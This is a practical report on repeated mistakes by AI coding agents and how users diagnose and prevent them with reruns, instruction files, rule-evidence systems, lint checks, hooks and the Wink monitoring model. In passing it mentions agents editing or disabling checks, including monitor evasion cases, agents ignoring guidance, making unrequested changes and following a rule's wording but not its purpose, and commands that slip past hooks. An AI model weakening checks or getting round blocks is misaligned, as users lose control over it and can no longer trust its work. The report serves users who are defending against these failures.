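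At some point, doing the work by hand is quicker than correcting the agent. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 38% of respondents said they worked without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than the task itself. Recognizing that point during a session is hard because the next correction might work.

The 50% chance in the illustrative model probably varies from mistake to mistake. Suppose that each correction works 80% of the time for half of an agent's mistakes, and only 20% of the time for the other half. The first correction then has a 50% chance of working. If it fails, the mistake is probably one of those that are harder to correct, so the second correction has a 32% chance, and the third 24%. If a round takes seven minutes and fixing the problem by hand takes 25, another round saves time on average only if its chance of working is above 28% (7 ÷ 25). In this example,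 the user would do better to take over after two failed corrections. A longer manual job would justify more attempts.

### Time saved overall

Most users say agents save them time despite the extra work. In Agarwal and colleagues' survey, technical staff at JetBrains reported saving time in 91% of their evaluations of coding agents, with a median of 10 hours in the past week. JetBrains sells AI coding tools, so its staff may be unusually good at using them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of respondents said agents had reduced their workload. Half of all respondents reported a reduced workload but also found at least five supervision activities very demanding.

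Users could give these answers and still lose a lot of time to repeated mistakes. For example, an agent that saves 12 hours of coding but requires two hours of repeated corrections still saves 10 hours overall. Hours also don't measure how tiring the work is. Among the technical staff at JetBrains, 51% said agents had lowered their cognitive load, but 31% said agents had raised it.

People can also be badly wrong about the time they save. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) discusses a trial by the research group METR in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR's own paper on the trial, describes a developer who lost at least an hour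 trying to solve a problem with AI before reverting everything. The trial is a reason to be cautious about the 10 hours, but it doesn't show that current agents slow people down, because the tools it tested are long out of date.

Records of completed work avoid that problem, but they can miss extra work that appears later. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster than their output. The data doesn't show how many of the bugs were repeated mistakes.

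### Trust and giving up

In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who more often got plausible but incorrect output were less likely to think agents were worth their cost, though the correlation was modest (−0.26).

Mittal and colleagues found that users who had experienced a kind of failure were almost 0.9 points more willing, on a five-point scale, to delegate again than users who had only imagined it. One explanation is that the first group had learned how to deal with it. But the study recruited people who use agents frequently, so anyone who had given up after a bad experience was unlikely to take part.

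*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that in experiments with robots, apologies, explanations and promises restored less trust as failures accumulated, and a broken promise reduced trust more sharply than a failure after a simpler response. If people react to coding agents in the same way, an agent that uses npm again after a correction could lose more trust if it had said "I won't use npm again" than if it had only fixed the mistake.

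Some users restrict the agent instead of abandoning it. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI agents as companions, describes a user whose agent changed files on their computer and broke its own messaging connection. The user then gave it read-only access, which prevents a repeat but means the user has to make any file changes themselves.

### Who does the extra work

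Experts probably make more corrections because they notice more mistakes, while less experienced users are more likely to accept a repeated mistake or get stuck. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to rate each user's expertise in the task. The results below are for sessions that ran into trouble, such as failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

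| Outcome of troubled sessions | Novices | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence, such as passing tests | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate to expert) |
| Failed with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the study can't show independently that experts notice more mistakes, because one sign it used to rate expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user.

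Knowing the subject may not be enough to use an agent well. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) observed four engineers who program industrial robots. Experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots for their success with an agent. They also asked the agent to make trivial changes that they could have made by hand. The evidence is weak because the study had only four participants and used an older open-weight model, but it suggests that people have to learn when correcting an agent is worth the effort.

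A user who doesn't notice a repeated mistake avoids the work of correcting it, at least for a while. In SWE-chat, 65.0% of agent-written code survived when the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 55.9% when the user also wrote some of the code. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could mean the code was better or that users examined it less closely.

If the user doesn't catch the mistake, a colleague may have to. In Agarwal and colleagues' survey, 55% of those who answered had handled colleagues' work that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads were more likely to have done so than other staff (73% compared with 50%), but didn't report benefiting more from AI themselves.

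## Finding the cause and stopping the repetition

When an agent runs `npm install` after being corrected, the command looks the same in the log whether compaction removed the correction, the model copied an earlier command, or npm was its default. A user can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the agent. This takes effort, so it makes most sense for a mistake that is serious or keeps coming back. If a program can easily recognize the mistake, blocking it is often quicker than finding the cause.

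### A procedure for one repeated mistake

1. **Save the starting point.** Copy the project and the conversation as they were just before the lapse. In Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, a user can fork a conversation at an earlier turn. The checkpoints in Kiro's *Never lose your way* restore files the agent changed. A separate copy of the whole project is safer if the agent also ran shell commands.
2. **Check whether the correction was in the context.** Look for a compaction, or a handover to a subagent, between the correction and the lapse. Read the summary if the harness shows it. The stored transcript can't settle this, because it may keep messages that the model can no longer read.
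3. **Rerun from the same point without changes.** This measures how often the lapse happens.
4. **Rerun from the same point with the correction restated.**
5. **Run a fresh session with the correction but without the rejected code.** Remove leftovers from the disk too, such as npm's `package-lock.json`.
6. **Run a fresh session with neither.** This gives the agent's default rate.

Every run should use the same model, settings and request, and the request shouldn't mention a package manager. A run can stop as soon as the agent chooses an install command.

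If the correction was in an instruction file, the second step includes checking that the file loaded. Claude Code's `/memory` command lists the instruction files in the current session. Anthropic notes that Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, not AGENTS.md, so a rule only in AGENTS.md won't load unless CLAUDE.md imports or links to it.

If the harness hides the summary, the user can ask a copy of the session which of their instructions still apply. A reply that includes the pnpm rule suggests the correction survived, although the agent may have worked out the rule from the project's files. If the rule is missing from the reply, the test is inconclusive.

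### Ten runs per condition in the npm session

The counts in this table are invented. They give the number of runs out of ten in which the agent used npm.

| Same point, unchanged | Same point, restated | Fresh, with the correction | Fresh, with neither | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 | The correction lost its effect during the session, and the agent returned to its default |
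| 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | Something in the session, such as copied commands, outweighs even a recent reminder |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | 9 | The correction is too weak or unclear to override a habit or the project's own files |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The lapse is rare, or the reruns left out something that caused it |

Suppose the user gets 7, 1, 0 and 6. The agent often chooses npm in this project when nobody has objected to it. The correction prevents that in a fresh session, so its wording is clear enough. At turn 40, though, the agent uses npm about as often as if the user had never corrected it, and restating the rule almost stops it. The agent need not be copying a failed command, because it uses npm nearly as often in a session without one.

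Checking the context can show why the correction lost its effect, which the counts don't show. If the harness compacted the transcript at turn 31 and the summary doesn't mention pnpm, the compaction is the likely cause. If the user's exact words were still in the context, it's more likely that they were too far back or were competing with other instructions.

If the results were 7, 6, 0 and 0, the user would still need to find out whether the problem came from the transcript or from files on the disk. They could test this by restoring `package-lock.json` and repeating the fresh runs.

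One run per condition is weak evidence. If the agent uses npm 70% of the time whatever the user does, a single rerun after restating the rule will look like a success 30% of the time. Ten runs per condition are much better but still give a rough estimate. Using npm in 7 of ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%, so a difference between 7 and 6 is not evidence that restating the rule helped. A gap as large as 7 against 1 would occur only about 2% of the time if restating the rule made no difference. Even zero uses in ten runs doesn't prove the problem is fixed, since an agent that still uses npm a quarter of the time has a 6% chance of avoiding it in all ten.

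*Autohealing Moneybot* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version of this kind of testing for Moneybot, Cash App's financial assistant. Moneybot sometimes told customers that they had a personal account without looking it up. The test for this fault begins with a question about wire transfers, because that earlier question prompts the wrong guess. A fresh session with only the account question might have missed the fault.

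The system runs each test ten times, or twenty if the fault appears only once. If the fault never appears, the system leaves the report for a person to review. The system can miss rare faults, because a fault that occurs in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten runs. After a fix, the system compares the new failure rate with the earlier one.

It is still worth trying to reproduce a failure before fixing it. The system has helped produce more than 40 verified fixes, but it has also identified more than 100 reported failures that no longer occurred because the underlying system had improved. A user who can't reproduce a failure may not need to fix it, unless one more occurrence would do serious damage.

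### Remedies that don't depend on the cause

Some remedies target one cause. A constraint register is meant for cases where summaries drop rules, rewording failure records for cases where the agent copies commands from them, a rollback for cases where old assumptions persist, and a list of rejected approaches for cases where the agent keeps cycling back to them. The remedies in this table can help with any cause and are listed from weakest to strongest.

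| Remedy | How it works | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating | Puts the correction near the end of the context | Someone has to notice the lapse | The model ignores it, or it loses its effect again |
| Instruction file | Loads the rule into every session | Space in the context and regular upkeep | The model ignores it, or rules become outdated or conflict |
| Test or lint rule | Reports an error after the mistake | Writing, maintaining and running the check | It misses a variant, or the agent weakens the check |
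| Permission rule or hook | Refuses or rewrites the action before it runs | Setup, and extra steps after a refusal | It misses a variant, or stops legitimate work |

### Restating the correction, by hand or automatically

Restating a rule takes a few seconds, and in the controlled inbox experiment it more than halved the number of sessions with deletions. But the user has to notice that the agent has broken the rule, or guess when it is about to. *Wink*, Meta's correction system, automatically detects these lapses and restates the rule.

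Wink's developers read hundreds of runs that users had marked with "Dislike" and sorted the misbehavior into three groups. Specification drift covers ignored instructions and changes nobody requested. Reasoning problems are mostly loops. Tool call failures are bad calls that the agent repeats without correcting. The developers then used a model to search for these problems in about 43,000 runs from five weeks of normal use.

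| Misbehavior | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Didn't follow instructions | 15.95% |
| Tool call failures | 14.02% |
| Unrequested changes | 6.62% |
| Infinite loops | 5.21% |
| Any of these | 29.2% |

The developers required the classifiers to be right in at least 80% of the cases they flagged, so some of these are false alarms. Agents running Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model, failed to follow instructions less often than those running Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.19% of runs compared with 18.69%), but got stuck in loops more often (3.59% compared with 2.18%).

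*Wink* uses a second model to read the transcript at regular intervals (every five steps in one experiment) while the agent keeps working. If the second model finds a problem, it writes guidance, which the harness inserts after one of the agent's next actions. In one run, a user had asked for a particular review tool in its "thorough" mode, but the agent started gathering and reading the code itself. The guidance named the tool and the mode, and the agent then used them.

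The recovery rate of about 90% for runs with a single correction probably overstates the system's effectiveness, because some of those agents would have recovered without help. Two experiments with a comparison group found smaller benefits. In one, the second model flagged misbehavior in 18.61% of its checks when it only monitored the agent, and in 15.14% when it also gave guidance. In the other, a 15-day trial on live traffic, guidance reduced engineers' interventions per session by 4.2% and tokens by 5.3%. Those averages include sessions in which Wink had nothing to correct, so the effect on the other sessions was probably larger.

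An agent can ignore guidance, just as it can ignore a user's reminder. When the developers read a sample of runs that hadn't recovered, the agent had ignored the guidance in 37% of them. Guidance can also arrive after the agent has already recovered. In cases of specification drift, it sometimes led the agent to stop and ask the user, which may be the right response but adds to the user's work.

### Instruction files

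Anthropic recommends adding a rule to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. The rule should be specific enough to check. For example, "Run `npm test` before committing" is better than "Test your changes". For the npm session, "Install packages with `pnpm add`" would be better than "Use the right package manager".

This adds almost no overhead, and it worked in nearly every run of Zhu and colleagues' test on open-source projects. But McMillan's rule about comments was much less reliable. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, tried two popular sets of rules and project notes with the coding agent Cline and reported that Cline could disregard both. The group attributed this to the fact that the files "just add text".

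Agents may follow rules less reliably when instruction files are long. Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines because it says longer files reduce compliance, but McMillan detected no effect of length. McMillan's experiment measured compliance with only one rule, so it doesn't rule out problems in long files with many rules that all apply.

Keeping a rules file up to date may matter more than keeping it short. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experienced programmers for *ZORO* and found that they tended to add rules without revising the old ones. One said that when the file became bloated, the agent started applying rules where they didn't belong. Anthropic warns that if two rules conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily, so a user who adds "use pnpm" should search for an older line that recommends npm. Rules that apply only to certain files can go in a separate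 file that Claude Code loads when it reads matching files, but a rule about install commands must always be loaded.

### Requiring evidence for each rule

Zoro, the system that Ma and colleagues built, makes an agent show that it has followed a rule before it can mark a step as complete. It works with several existing agents, including Claude Code and Codex:

1. The agent writes a plan for the task.
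2. Another model rewrites the plan, attaching the relevant rules to each step.
3. The user chooses how strictly to enforce each rule. A non-strict rule is only a reminder, a strict rule requires evidence, and a testable rule also requires a unit test.
4. The agent does the step and submits its evidence with a command.
5. If evidence is missing, the command for completing the step fails and lists the rules that still need it.

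In Ma and colleagues' example, an agent tries to finish a database change without converting the existing records. The command fails with an error message that includes the rule about existing data, so the agent goes back and writes the conversion. The message also puts the rule near the end of the context again, which should help if the original is now far back or was lost in compaction.

Ma and colleagues tested four versions of the system on nine substantial tasks, 36 sessions in total. The agent was Cline with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two software engineers graded the results and counted a rule as broken if the agent violated it even once in a session.

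| Version | Rules followed | Features completed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in AGENTS.md only | 51% | 64% |
| Agent also marks steps as complete | 55% | 65% |
| Rules attached to the plan as well | 68% | 61% |
| Evidence required as well | 80% | 77% |

The improvement in rule-following from 51% to 80% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences in completed features could be. Each version ran only once per task, and the researchers wrote both test projects and their rules, so the gain might be quite different on other projects.

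The gain was largest for process rules, which govern how the agent works, such as asking before it installs a package. Compliance with these rose from 35% to 87%, while compliance with rules about the code itself rose from 59% to 75%. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents can often infer coding rules from the existing code, which doesn't show process rules. Process instructions were also among the constraints most often left out of summaries in Salle and colleagues' study, so this kind of enforcement may be especially useful for process rules.

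The system achieved more than half of the total gain when it attached rules to the plan without requiring evidence. Users can try a simpler version by asking the agent to write a plan in a file and list the relevant corrections under each step. DAPLab recommends a similar checklist, in which the agent reviews and tests each step before checking it off.

The full system used about four times as many tokens as ordinary sessions. In a separate study, all 12 experienced users said they would use such a system every day, but five reported a higher mental load. The share of enforced rules that passed rose from 77.9% in the first task to 94.4% in the second, after users had clarified some of the rules. However, the tasks and the enforced rules differed, and the study had no comparison group.

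An agent's evidence that it followed a rule doesn't prove that it did. Agents sometimes followed the exact wording of a rule but not its purpose. One user prohibited showing personal information, and the agent left out a customer ID that the user needed. The user fixed this by listing what did and didn't count as personal information. For a rule like "use pnpm", checking the command with a program takes less work and is more reliable than having the agent write a justification.

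### Tests and lint rules

A lint rule is an automated check that scans code for a pattern without running the program. In the npm project, a check could fail whenever `package-lock.json` exists. It would catch the new file before anyone committed it, though it wouldn't stop the agent from running `npm install`. The error message could include instructions to delete the file and use pnpm.

The check has to run automatically, for example after every edit or before every commit. Kiro gives its agent compiler errors, type warnings and lint results from the code editor as the agent works. The company behind Kiro reports that this reduced manual corrections, but it is describing its own product, and general coding errors are easier to detect than most user preferences.

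A check also covers only what its author anticipated. The `package-lock.json` check would miss an agent that ran npm and then deleted the file. An agent can even edit or disable the check, as in the monitor evasion cases Transluce found. The user can reduce that risk by running the check where the agent can't change it.

### Permission rules and hooks

A permission rule makes the harness allow an action, ask the user first or deny it. A hook allows finer control because its script can read the proposed command. In the npm session, a `PreToolUse` hook in Claude Code could block any `npm install` command and return "This project uses pnpm. Run `pnpm add` instead." The message should name the alternative because the agent still has to finish the task.

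The rule has to match every form of the command. `npm i` does the same thing as `npm install`, and a command such as `cd app && npm install` doesn't begin with npm. A script that calls npm would bypass a hook that checks only the command the agent typed.

**Asking the user to approve an action is a weaker safeguard than denying it.** *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) analyzed a week of internal data from Kiro's command-line tool. Tool calls triggered a permission prompt 15.8% of the time, and users approved 97.1% of the prompts. In 13.4% of sessions, users had turned approvals off from the start. A user who approves almost everything could easily approve a repeated mistake.

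With Kiro's new option, a model reviews actions that no permission rule covers. It approves the ones it judges safe, blocks unsafe ones and asks the user about the rest. The model would probably approve `npm install`, because the command is a mistake only in this project. A deny rule would block it, since Kiro applies the user's rules before the model's review. The user can create such a rule from Kiro's approval prompt, so that the refusal also applies to later attempts.

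**Blocking a command doesn't stop agents from trying it.** Kiro's February 2026 post *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)* describes agents writing commands such as `cd src && npm test`, which change to a folder and then run something there. Kiro's command tool rejects `cd` and has a separate setting, `cwd`, for choosing the folder. The pattern appeared in 3.46% of shell calls and affected 18% of sessions. Every attempt failed, and the agent needed an average of 2.7 turns to recover. Sometimes it didn't fully recover within the session.

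The tool's description already explained the `cwd` setting, and Kiro attributes the problem to habits from training data. Kiro decided to have the harness rewrite the command, run it, and then remind the agent of the correct form.

| Measure | Before | After (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Commands with this pattern that fail | 100% | About 0% |
| Sessions affected | 18% | About 0% |

The "after" figures are projections, not measurements. Even if they are correct, they don't show that the agent will stop writing `cd`, because a rewritten command no longer counts as a failure. Rewriting the commands may still be good enough for the user.

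Clearer text can work when the agent lacks information. Kiro's agents also searched for files with `*.py`, which doesn't include subfolders in Kiro's search tool. This wasn't in the tool's description. After Kiro added one line to the description, the share of searches with the wrong pattern fell from 26.10% to 0.30% in production. So it is worth checking whether the agent knows the right command before building a system to rewrite the wrong one.

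Rewriting a command is safe only when the replacement does what the user wants. Changing `cd src && npm test` to `npm test` with the working directory set to `src` is straightforward. Replacing `npm` with `pnpm` is riskier because the two programs don't accept all the same options. A hook that blocks the command and returns the alternative would take an extra turn but avoid an incorrect rewrite.

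**Blocks can stop legitimate work.** Cline's *recursive self improvement for coding agents* describes two tasks that failed because a loop detector shut down the agent. The agents were right to repeat the command, which checked on a long-running job. In the npm project, a ban on every npm command would also stop the agent from working in a documentation folder where the user had allowed npm.

A block should therefore cover as few commands and folders as possible, and the refusal should tell the agent to ask the user when the task really requires the command. If Kiro's model review blocks an action in three steps in a row, Kiro goes back to asking the user and gives the reason for the block. The user can then change the rule or help the agent find another way to do the task.
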